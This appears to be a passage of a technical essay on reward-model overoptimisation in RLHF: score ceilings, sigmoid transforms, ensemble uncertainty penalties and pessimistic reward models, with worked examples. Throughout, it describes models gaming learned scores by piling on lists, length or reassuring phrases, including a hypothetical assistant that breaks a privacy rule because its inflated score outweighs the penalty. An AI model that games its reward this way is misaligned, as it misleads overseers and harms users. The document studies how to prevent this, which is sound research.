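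Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under their objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. For a largest reward of 10 and an allowed excess of 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. The proof holds only if the reward has a maximum, and their experiments use a moderate λ chosen by trial, which gives a much weaker guarantee. Even the full guarantee covers only the average, so individual answers can exceed the limit by more than ε.

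They defend the average by arguing that enforcing safety on every answer would make training focus on the single worst violation, which they consider brittle. That objection applies less to RePO, which penalises the average of the adjusted costs, not the worst one. But if the cost model wrongly marks some harmless answers as unsafe, RePO's adjusted average may never reach zero, in which case λ climbs to its maximum and the model learns to avoid those harmless answers.

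Such mistakes may be common. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from comparisons, and Pandit and colleagues show that this can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because people compared it with even safer ones. They also find that the model reacts to words such as "dangerous" in harmless text. Of 1,000 answers to their own test prompts, the cost model marked 94 as safe. Their replacement model marked 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of those.

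RePO's experiments used the same kind of cost model, which may have counted some harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4o's stricter percentages can't show whether it did, because GPT-4o mostly judged different prompts. The estimate that a third of answers stayed unsafe depends on the cost model's accuracy, but the arithmetic of the offset doesn't.

On 1,172 prompts, people judged answers from Certifiable Safe RLHF less harmful than those from Safe RLHF 677 times and more harmful 455 times. The two methods differ in both the cost model and the penalty, so this comparison doesn't show which change helped.

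Limits on average cost remain in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts Safe RLHF's limit on expected cost for its language model experiment. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies such a limit without retraining the model. Its method finds a single weight on the cost from a small set of sample questions, then uses it to choose among candidate answers to new questions. If the sample contains many very safe answers, the weight is lower, so an unsafe answer to an unrelated question needs less extra helpfulness to be chosen.

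## Does limiting how high the learned score can go prevent the offset?

Limiting the learned moral score prevents the offset if the penalty for a violation is larger than the most that the moral score and the task reward could add together. This is hard to achieve when an agent earns points at every step, and a penalty that large also blocks violations that would do real good. In experiments on overoptimisation, some limits kept models from deteriorating, but clipping to a moving range, a common kind of limit, failed completely.

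### When a ceiling rules out every offset

Recall that a violation pays when

(T_break − T_keep) + (M_break − M_keep) > λ

Suppose a designer confines the moral score M to a range of width B, such as 0 to B. Any two scores in that range differ by at most B, so a rule-breaking answer can lead a rule-keeping one by at most B moral points. If it can also lead by at most G points of task reward, the left side can't exceed B + G, and no violation pays as long as

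λ > B + G

If moral scores run from 0 to 6 and the task gain is at most 2, any penalty above 8 prevents the offset, because even the rule-keeping answer with the lowest moral score beats the rule-breaking answer with the highest. This helps in training, because the agent doesn't need to find the best rule-keeping answer before following the rule earns a higher total score. But the ceiling applies only to M. If the task reward has no upper limit, neither does G, and Alcaraz's objection still holds.

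In the patient-record example, a ceiling of 6 leaves the refusal at 5.2 and cuts the disclosure's moral score from 10.6 to 6. After the penalty of 5, the disclosure totals 1, so the refusal now scores much higher.

The ceiling doesn't yet guarantee that the offset is prevented, because the penalty of 5 is smaller than the range of 6. It worked because the refusal already had a good score. If the refusal had scored only 0.5, the disclosure would still have won. In the tablet example, where the two answers score 1 and 5 and the penalty is 3, a ceiling of 6 has no effect, and the ceiling would have to be below 4 to prevent the offset.

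A lower limit on the learned score matters as much as an upper limit. Without one, the rule-keeping answer could score arbitrarily low, and a rule-breaking answer at the upper limit could outscore it by any amount.

Whether a ceiling works also depends on where the scale's zero is, which the human comparisons don't determine. If the scoring model subtracted 5 from every answer to the caller's question, the refusal would score 0.2 and the disclosure 5.6. Both are under the ceiling of 6, so the disclosure would still win by 0.6 to 0.2 after its penalty. The designer therefore has to fix the zero first, for instance by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same question from each score.

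The guarantee also holds only if the agent receives the full penalty. If the designer scales λ by the violation detector's probability and B + G is 8, λ must exceed 20 to rule out a violation to which the detector assigns a probability of 0.4. No λ is large enough to rule out a violation that the detector misses entirely.

### When the agent earns points at every step

A ceiling on each step is much weaker than a ceiling on the whole episode. Suppose the moral score lies between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before. An agent that always earns the maximum collects

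1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

The range for the episode is therefore 100 points wide, and only a λ above 100 guarantees that a violation can't pay. Shorter episodes and steeper discounting reduce the total:

| Number of steps | Largest total, discount factor 0.99 | Largest total, discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 63 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 632 |
| No end | 100 | 1,000 |

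An agent needs only a small part of this range to offset a penalty of 5. If a violation raises the score from 0 to 1 at each later step, six steps add 5.8 points at a discount factor of 0.99. So if a disclosure keeps a caller talking for six more turns and each turn earns one point, the agent would still gain more than the penalty takes away, even with a ceiling of 1 per turn.

The designer could instead cap the total moral points the agent can earn in an episode. With a cap of 6 and a λ above 6 + G, later points could no longer offset the penalty. But once the agent had collected its 6 points, further good conduct would earn no more, and the rule penalties would be its only remaining moral incentive.

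### Limiting the score during training

The guarantee concerns which answer has the higher total. Limits might also help by giving the policy less reason to seek the extreme scores where a scoring model is least reliable. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this.

The experiment used Gemma2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and a scoring model trained on about 33,000 human-style comparisons. The scoring model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. The language model was then trained to raise its scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. After one pass through the data, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The win rates below are corrected for answer length, and 50 per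 cent means no improvement over the starting model.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate | Answer length relative to start |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.10% | 2.2 times |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.00% | 3.4 times |
| Subtracting the running mean and dividing by the standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 times |
| Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores so far | 66.98% | 1.3 times |
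| Centred sigmoid | 70.81% | 1.3 times |

Training on the unlimited score ruined the model. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, its reply began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads".

The centred sigmoid did best. It replaces an answer's score r with

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer that the starting model gave to the same question. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. It always lies between 0 and 1, so B is 1, and it doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is. If the reference in the patient-record example is the refusal, the refusal gets 0.5 and the disclosure 0.996. The disclosure leads by half a point, and the penalty of 5 is ten times what is needed to prevent it.

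Fu and colleagues also found that the scoring model's predicted preferences tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 80 per cent but became unreliable above that. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80 per cent preference corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference. If a moral scoring model had the same weakness, most of a 5-point lead would fall in the range where its scores are unreliable.

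A limited range did not prevent overoptimisation by itself. Another curve tested also ran from 0 to 1, but it stayed almost flat until an answer scored well above the reference answer, then rose steeply. The policy trained with it learned slowly and overoptimised later in training. The ordinary sigmoid is steepest at the reference answer's score, where training starts, and flattens as scores rise.

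Fu and colleagues report that the centred sigmoid did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training, but it kept the model good for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training. Over a second pass through the data, the win rate held up with the sigmoid but declined with the rescaled scores.

These experiments had no rule penalty, and the scores measured general quality. Language models did almost all the judging. In a check of 200 answers from a sigmoid-trained model, two of the researchers preferred those answers 70 and 71.5 per cent of the time, close to the judge model's 68.5 per cent.

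### Why clipping failed

Clipping did as badly as no limit, probably because the ceiling rose during training. The method cut off scores more than one standard deviation from their running mean, and training raises that mean. This explanation is an inference from the formula, not a result of the experiment.

Suppose scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling is 1. As the policy learns to give answers that score about 1, the mean drifts up towards 1 and the ceiling rises towards 2. Answers scoring 2 then earn more than answers scoring 1, so the policy's scores can keep rising indefinitely.

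Another test in the same paper supports this explanation. When Fu and colleagues capped every score at 5, the model deteriorated much less. Increasing the KL penalty tenfold had a similar effect.

However, a moving range can't fully explain why clipping failed, because the successful rescaling method also used one. The difference may be that clipping always counts a point inside the range as a full point, while rescaling counts it for less as the range widens. If the lowest and highest scores so far are −5 and 5, rescaling makes each original point worth 0.1. If the policy then finds an answer that scores 15, each point is worth only 0.05. Widening the range therefore weakens the policy's incentive to raise the score, relative to the KL penalty.

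A moving ceiling can also invalidate the guarantee for rule penalties, which depends on how large λ is relative to the width of the range. Clipping to one standard deviation on either side makes that width two standard deviations, so if the scores spread out during training, a λ that was large enough at the start may become too small.

### A smaller benefit under another algorithm

PPO relies on a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions erratic, and Fu and colleagues think much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from avoiding this. They prove that if every step's reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is here the discount factor. They used γ = 0.999, which makes the limit a million, so the proof alone guarantees little stability. In practice, the scoring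 model scores each answer only once, at the end, so its rewards don't add up over many steps.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. Under GRPO, the sigmoid helped less:

| Model | Result under GRPO |
|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Stable with or without the sigmoid |
| Gemma2-9B | Mild late decline with or without it |
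| Llama3.1-8B | Win rate fell from about 68% to 52% without it, and ended near 62% with it |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Win rate of about 84% without it and 81% with it |

With PPO, by contrast, the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero without the sigmoid and stayed stable with it.

Dividing by the standard deviation may also help explain the smaller benefit, though the paper doesn't test this. Suppose four of five sampled answers score 5 points above the reference and the fifth scores 7. The sigmoid turns these scores into the nearly equal values 0.993 and 0.999. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation then enlarges the difference, so the fifth answer gets the same advantage as it would without the sigmoid. A hard ceiling at 5 would make all five rewards identical, so no answer would have an advantage over the others.

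GRPO's rescaling doesn't affect the guarantee, because it preserves the order of the totals. If every rule-breaking answer has a lower total than every rule-keeping one before rescaling, the same is true afterward.

### Making each further point count for less

Wang and colleagues reached a related formula by asking what training should aim for. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is

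p = σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the sigmoid function. They want the trained model to favour each answer in proportion to its original probability multiplied by p^(1/γ), where γ is again the weight on the KL penalty. The best policy for a score u multiplies that probability by e^(u/γ) instead, so the two match if e^u = p, which gives

u = log p = log σ(r − r_ref)

Far below the reference, u rises by almost one point for each point of r. Above it, the gains shrink quickly:

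| Score relative to reference | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | −10.0 |
| −5 | 0.007 | −5.0 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |

The two answers in the earlier example beat the reference 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time. With γ at 1, training on the original scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by 10, while training with the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01.

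The log-sigmoid has a ceiling of 0 but no floor, so a fixed penalty can't rule out every offset. There is still a useful partial guarantee. With equal task rewards, a violation pays only if

log p_break − log p_keep > λ

Since p_break is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the condition can hold only if p_keep is less than e^−λ, which is about 5 per cent when λ is 3 and 0.7 per cent when λ is 5. A penalty of 3 therefore prevents the offset whenever some rule-keeping answer would beat the reference at least one time in 20.

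Whether the transformation prevents the offset therefore depends on the reference. If the reference is the refusal in the patient-record example, the refusal has a p of 50 per cent and the disclosure can't win. If the designer picks a reference with a score of 12, the refusal's p falls to 0.1 per cent. The transformed scores are then −6.8 for the refusal and −1.6 for the disclosure, a gap of 5.2, so the disclosure wins again despite the penalty of 5. Wang and colleagues note that, in training generally, the transformation has no effect if the reference is too high and stops learning too early if it is too low.

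### Why the sum acts like "good on both"

Adding log-sigmoid scores has a meaning that adding the original scores lacks. The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a product:

log p₁ + log p₂ = log(p₁ × p₂)

If people judge the two properties of a given answer independently, p₁ × p₂ is the probability that the answer is good on both.

The table returns to Wang and colleagues' two answers, with the probability that each beats its reference on helpfulness and on harmlessness. The original scores are the logarithms of the odds:

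| | First property | Second property | Sum of original scores | Probability of good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 0.9 (2.2 points) | 0.9 (2.2 points) | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided answer | 0.45 (−0.2 points) | 0.99 (4.6 points) | 4.4 | 0.45 |

The original sums are equal, but with the log-sigmoid and γ set to 1, training favours the balanced answer by 0.81 to 0.45, or about 1.8 to 1.

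Some trading remains possible, since an answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 still beats one with 0.9 and 0.5. But raising a probability from 0.5 to 1 only doubles the product, so a high score on one property can't make up for a very low score on the other unless the alternative answer is also poor.

To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, using PPO with several strengths of KL penalty. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the original scores. An answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's typical answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum produced more wins, including in best-of-n sampling and in training that stayed close to the starting model. Little overoptimisation happens in those two settings, so the improvement there probably came from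 how the scores combine.

Transforming a single score also helped in their experiments. Models trained on the original harmlessness score often told users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, and models trained on the original helpfulness score overused lists. The transformation reduced both habits. It measures each score relative to a reference answer's score, then applies a log-sigmoid. The first step alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid alone made results worse.

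Fu and colleagues found a weaker effect when they tested the log-sigmoid on a single score. Its length-corrected win rate was 47.56 per cent, far above the unlimited score's 0.10 per cent but slightly below the starting model's. The length correction accounts for part of the shortfall, since the uncorrected win rate was 53.79 per cent. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, the log-sigmoid scored 4.82 out of 10 and the starting model 4.56.

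The two papers differ in models, data and KL penalties, so their results don't contradict each other. Fu and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method. But their result is consistent with the log-sigmoid having no lower limit, since very bad answers can still produce large negative rewards that destabilize PPO's critic. The case for using the log-sigmoid to combine scores is stronger than the case for using it to limit a single score.

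### Stopping where each score begins to mislead

Neither sigmoid shows where a score stops being informative. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to measure that point and stop raising the score there. They define a score's proxy point as the value above which raising the score makes the true result worse.

They ran a small test, training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the line's wording matched what the person had said, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic measures of word choice and variety as the true standard, instead of human ratings.

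When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either score alone, performance on the true standard rose and then fell. They used these runs to estimate how that performance depends on both scores together. The best combination of scores differed from the pair of values at which performance had peaked in the single-score runs, which they attribute to correlation between the scores.

The same could happen with moral scores. Suppose gentle wording raises both a compassion score and a respect score. An agent trying to raise both has twice the incentive to add gentle wording, and may add too much before either score reaches the limit that looked safe when each score was tested alone.

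They then tried several ways to make training stop at the joint proxy points. The best version keeps the model as close as possible to where it started while requiring each score to match its proxy point exactly. Training adjusts a weight on each score, which grows while the score is too low and can become negative if it is too high. Further points then count against the model, whereas under an ordinary ceiling they would have no effect.

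The exact version ended slightly ahead of one that required each score to be at or above its proxy point, and both beat ordinary PPO with a fixed weighting chosen from ten trial runs. A third version, the closest to a plain ceiling, maximised the scores but forbade either from exceeding its proxy point. It did worse than the other two, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. When they trained for three times as long, the exact version held its performance better than ordinary PPO.

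Setting the limits 10 per cent too low made the model improve faster at first but level off sooner, while setting them 10 per cent too high let it overoptimise. Limits from the separate runs also did worse than the joint limits.

All of these methods need some access to the true standard. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the work by searching for the limits during a single training run and checking each candidate against the true standard. The search worked well, but the range of workable limits was small, so it may have started near a good answer. For a moral score, each check would need careful judges to rate what the agent had done.

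The limits also apply to a score's average. In the patient-record example, an assistant that refuses nine callers and discloses a record to the tenth has an average moral score of 5.7. It would meet an average limit of 6 even though the disclosure scores 10.6. Stopping points can therefore make the average score more reliable, but they don't provide the guarantee that a ceiling on every answer can.

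*IR³* (2026) proposes dividing a learned reward into a part that looks sound and a part linked to exploitation, then limiting only the average of the second part. An adjustable weight enforces the limit, as λ does in Safe RLHF. How well this works depends on dividing the reward correctly, since the limit doesn't apply to exploitation that ends up in the sound part.

### What a ceiling leaves open

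A penalty larger than the whole range of the moral score also blocks genuine offsets. In the paramedic example, disclosing the allergy scores 6 points more than refusing, which outweighs the penalty of 5. If the two scores are 8 and 2, a ceiling of 6 reduces the difference to 4, which is less than the penalty, so the assistant refuses.

A ceiling on the learned score hides real differences above it, even between plans that break no rules. If the ceiling is 6, plans that score 7 and 12 both count as 6, and the agent picks whichever earns more task reward. A smooth curve keeps the two plans in order but leaves so small a gap between them that a small gain in task reward can outweigh it.

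A high ceiling preserves these distinctions but still allows spurious offsets below it, as happened with the medical checklists that failed this year. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* already clipped the weighted sum to between 0 and 1, and the model still made up for missing advice with easy points. Its average coverage after training was only 32 out of 100, so the ceiling can hardly have affected its scores.

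In the car accident checklist, listing the warning signs is worth 10 points and the other criteria are worth 223 together. A designer would have to make that criterion worth more than 223 points to guarantee that no combination of the others could make up for omitting the warning signs. Tripling it would only raise it to 30, which may be one reason why tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help.

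*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) offers a way to detect this before training. Its "failure score retention" is the largest share of the points an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion. For the car accident checklist, that share is at least 96 per cent if the warning signs count as essential. It falls below half only when there is a single essential criterion and it outweighs all the other criteria combined.

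The checklist experiments used GRPO, a training algorithm that may have made the problem worse because it rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers. If every sampled answer omits the key advice, training can strongly reinforce an answer that names one more item than the others, even though its reward is only slightly higher. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 does not prevent this.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, report a similar failure with another 0-to-1 reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical checklists, and the judge, GPT-5.4, preferred its answers to the untrained model's in only 10.6 per cent of comparisons. Their replacement reward, which also stays between 0 and 1, is the harmonic mean of coverage (the weighted share of criteria met) and precision (the share of sentences that are necessary and correct). With this reward,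 the win rate rose to 68.0 per cent and answers became much shorter, while coverage stayed about the same.

The improvement comes partly from accounting for unnecessary and incorrect sentences, which the original reward ignored. But Ryu and colleagues also tried adding necessity and correctness to the checklist as two more items, and they report that the harmonic mean worked better. An answer with full coverage and a precision of 0.1 has a higher ordinary average (0.55) than an answer with 0.5 on both, but a lower harmonic mean (0.18 compared with 0.5).

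## Does marking down uncertain scores prevent the offset?

Marking down uncertain moral scores prevents the offset if the scoring model's uncertainty is much higher for the rule-breaking answer than for the rule-keeping one. It doesn't help if the model gives a wrong score with low uncertainty. In experiments, markdowns often greatly reduced overoptimisation, but none of those experiments included a rule penalty.

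### Two ways to mark down a score

A scoring model normally gives each answer one number, with no sign of how reliable that number is. The most common way to measure its reliability is to train an ensemble, which is several scoring models trained separately, and see how much they disagree. Training with an ensemble takes four steps:

1. Train, say, five scoring models on the same human comparisons, each from a different random starting point.
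2. Let the policy write an answer, and score it with all five.
3. Combine the five scores into one cautious score.
4. Use that score as M in the blended objective, and train the policy as usual.

Step 3 has two common versions:

Mean minus uncertainty: M = average score − k × uncertainty

Worst case: M = lowest score in the ensemble

The designer chooses k. Uncertainty can be the standard deviation or the variance of the scores.

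The models' scores also need a common zero, because the human comparisons don't set one. If one model's scores were all 100 points higher than another's, worst-case scoring would always use the lower model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this with the same kind of training term that centred Sparrow's preference scores on zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in scoring models, calls this centring crucial and says developers often overlook it.

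### The patient-record example with five models

With equal task rewards and mean-minus-uncertainty scoring, a violation pays only if

(average_break − average_keep) − k × (uncertainty_break − uncertainty_keep) > λ

Only the difference in uncertainty matters. If the models are equally unsure about both answers, the markdowns cancel.

In the patient-record example, the refusal scored 5.2, and the disclosure with 12 reassuring phrases scored 10.6 before its penalty of 5. Suppose five models agree on the refusal and on the disclosure's first four phrases. For each further phrase, two models add 0.3 points, one adds 0.8 and two add 1.3. The average is still 0.8 per phrase, but the standard deviation grows by 0.5 with each one. The full disclosure then scores 6.6, 6.6, 10.6, 14.6 and 14.6, with a standard deviation of 4:

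| How the five scores combine | Disclosure's moral score | Total after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Lowest score | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2.6 | −2.4 |

The refusal totals 5.2 in every row, so it loses to the disclosure under the plain average and wins under all three markdowns. Any k above 0.1 would change the outcome.

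The protection can fail if the disclosure gets longer. With k at 1, each further phrase adds 0.8 and loses 0.5, a net gain of 0.3, so a disclosure with 25 phrases would outscore the refusal again. Worst-case scoring fails at the same point, because even the lowest-scoring models add 0.3 per phrase. Setting k to at least 1.6 would prevent this, because each phrase would then lose at least as much as it gains. Subtracting half the variance also prevents it, because the variance grows with the square of the number of extra phrases, so the disclosure's total never rises above about 0.5.

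These results depend on the models disagreeing. If all five models add 0.8 for every phrase, the uncertainty is zero, every row of the table gives 10.6, and the disclosure scores higher, at 5.6 to 5.2.

### Two early experiments with opposite emphases

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They trained five proxies at a time on the same data with different random seeds, then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against them.

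In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies ended with gold scores about 30 per cent higher than single proxies, and about 75 per cent higher with the flipped labels. Neither worst-case scoring nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimisation. The plain average did when labels were flipped, because one model's inflated score can still raise the average.

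Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Both markdowns reduced overoptimisation, but they eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single proxy, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which also reduced performance considerably.

With flipped labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew during training to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on the average score, but to only about 1.2 times when it trained with the variance penalty. Optimising the average score therefore moved the policy towards answers that the models disagreed about, and the penalty mostly prevented this.

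Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels, and examined how much the models in an ensemble differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five scoring models using different seeds. All 25 scoring models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

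Varying the pretraining helped. In best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single model scored higher than the starting model's 85.3 per cent of the time, as judged by a larger scoring model. This rose to 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90 per cent for one whose members were pretrained separately.

Marking down uncertain scores added little. The plain average usually did as well, or nearly as well, as subtracting the standard deviation, and worst-case scoring did worse than both. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from averaging different models, whereas in Coste and colleagues' noisy best-of-n runs it was the markdown that prevented the decline.

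Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that ensembles failed to stop. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 per cent in the human comparisons to about 50 per cent. When they trained for good summaries, the summaries doubled in length. When they trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, every model in the ensemble rewarded the habit, so there was no disagreement to subtract from the score.

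Their explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The lists fit this explanation because they were about equally common among the answers people preferred and the answers people rejected.

Human judges can also cause an error that all the models share. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which taught the models no consistent bias. But if people consistently give too much credit for warm phrases, every model trained on their comparisons will learn to do the same. This may be the more serious problem for moral scores, since Sauter and Schirmer found that vivid descriptions of suffering shift people's judgments as well as models'.

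### What the size of the markdown assumes

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these methods are all versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the scoring model's beliefs with worse ones, but pays more the further it moves from them. The resulting score is

M = −γ log(average of e^(−Mᵢ/γ))

where Mᵢ is the score from model i. Here γ sets the price of moving away, and the paper suggests using the weight on the KL penalty. When γ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the formula gives the average. As γ approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the average minus the variance divided by 2γ, which is the variance penalty with k equal to 1/(2γ).

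With γ at 1, the full formula gives the disclosure a score of 7.5. The normal version subtracts half the variance and gives 2.6, below the lowest model's score of 6.6. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models' scores could produce a number that low. This excess caution happens to help in the example, but elsewhere it could block a violation that is worth the penalty even by the lowest model's score.

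A five-model ensemble also estimates the variance poorly, with a typical relative error of √(2/(5 − 1)), or about 71 per cent. If the true variance were 16, a markdown of half the variance should be 8, but the estimate from five models could easily make it 2 or 14. Reducing the error to 20 per cent would take 51 models.

Subtracting from the score for uncertainty is a cautious design choice. The paper also derives a version in which uncertainty raises the score, using a standard method that treats reinforcement learning as statistical inference. Subtraction makes sense only if the designer fears that the policy will exploit errors, and a large advantage for a rule-breaking answer is a good reason to fear this.

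### Cheaper measures of uncertainty

Running five large scoring models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that need less, such as one shared model with several small scoring layers on top, or a single model whose parameters are the average of several others'. But models that share more are more likely to make the same mistakes, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for shared pretraining. A model with averaged parameters gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to measure.

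In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure uncertainty with a small network instead of an ensemble. They train the network on typical answers to predict what the scoring model computes internally for each one. A new answer with a large prediction error is probably unlike the typical ones, so they subtract a multiple of the error from its score.

They tested this by choosing the best of 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model on three sets of problems with known solutions. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

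| How to choose among 512 answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Learned score minus uncertainty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest uncertainty, ignoring the score | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Marking down uncertain scores helped every time, but on the two harder sets, ignoring the learned score worked even better. A markdown reduces the influence of a bad score but doesn't remove it, so a designer should check that the moral score improves decisions at all before deciding how much to subtract from it.

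Yu and colleagues also found that larger prediction networks gave slightly worse results, even though they predicted the scoring model's internal values more accurately. The larger networks also predicted these values well for unusual answers, which made them worse at detecting those answers. A low prediction error therefore doesn't prove that the method will detect unfamiliar behaviour.

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to measure uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble, and none was best in all cases. For methods that leave the underlying language model unchanged, starting from a model already trained to score answers made more difference than the choice of method. Larger models gave diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The paper tested the methods on a fixed set of answer pairs and trained no policies, so its results don't show which measure would stay reliable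 when a policy is optimised against it.

The training algorithm also has to preserve the markdown. GRPO treats all the rewards in a group of answers as equally reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead adjusts how strongly each answer affects training according to uncertainty estimates calibrated to match how often the model is wrong. It reports less exploitation and better answers than ordinary GRPO on three preference datasets, one of them about safety.

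### Lowering the scores that optimisation finds

Another approach trains the scoring model itself to be pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary scoring model and then repeat two steps. They use it to pick the best of several answers, and then adjust it so that its picks score lower relative to a set of reference answers. To keep the model from marking everything down, they also require it to go on fitting the human comparisons. The model they look for minimises

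(average score of its own picks − average score of the reference answers) + β × error on the human comparisons

where β sets how closely the model must fit the comparisons.

In the patient-record example, the model would pick the disclosure with 12 phrases, so training would lower that disclosure's score unless the comparisons showed that people prefer it. Because this doesn't require models to disagree, it could correct an extrapolation error they share, such as giving a twelfth phrase as much credit as the first, if the comparisons contain no answers that long. It couldn't correct a bias in the comparisons themselves, because a model without that bias would fit them worse.

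Using the pessimistic model to choose summaries of Reddit posts raised their win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on this model with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting point but still roughly matched or outperformed several established methods. Their theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose answers resemble those in the comparison data.

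### Staying close to the data

A designer can also keep the policy away from answers that the scoring model can't score reliably. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, train the scoring model to also predict the next word or word fragment in its own training answers. They call a fragment unsupported if the model gives it no probability at that point in the text. When training the policy, they assign every unsupported fragment the lowest possible value and leave the other values unchanged.

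Their measurements show why this could work. They compared the policy's answers with the starting model's, using a gold model as the standard. The proxy picked the better answer 75.9 per cent of the time when the answers contained only supported fragments, but only 58.1 per cent of the time, not far above chance, when they contained unsupported ones. Ordinary training produced more and more unsupported answers.

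Dai and colleagues' method kept the gold score rising throughout training with proxies of three sizes. Ensembles of four proxies still overoptimised, whether they used worst-case scoring or a variance penalty. Dai and colleagues also tried to hold the proxy score at a stopping point, as Moskovitz and colleagues had proposed, but the gold score kept changing.

The method would stop the long disclosure only if a twelfth reassuring phrase in a row were unlike anything in the comparison data. If the data included long, warm answers that revealed private details, the disclosure would count as supported and keep its full score. Even among supported answers, the proxy was wrong about a quarter of the time. Dai and colleagues add that their method assumes a well-trained scoring model, and that an unfamiliar question may have no supported answer.

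Rules are also most likely to need exceptions on unfamiliar questions. In the paramedic example, disclosing the allergy gained 6 points and lost 5. If emergencies are rare in the comparison data, its score may be less certain, and an extra markdown of more than 1 point would make the assistant refuse to disclose it. A low ceiling on the score could also cause a refusal, but a designer can reduce a markdown by collecting more judgments about emergencies.

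### When people disagree about what is right

Scoring models can disagree because they were trained on too few comparisons, or because the people who made the comparisons disagreed. More data reduces the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. For example, people may disagree about whether a hospital should tell a worried father that his adult daughter is a patient, because some think this is kind and others think it violates her privacy. Collecting a thousand more judgments would show more precisely how people are split, but they would still disagree.

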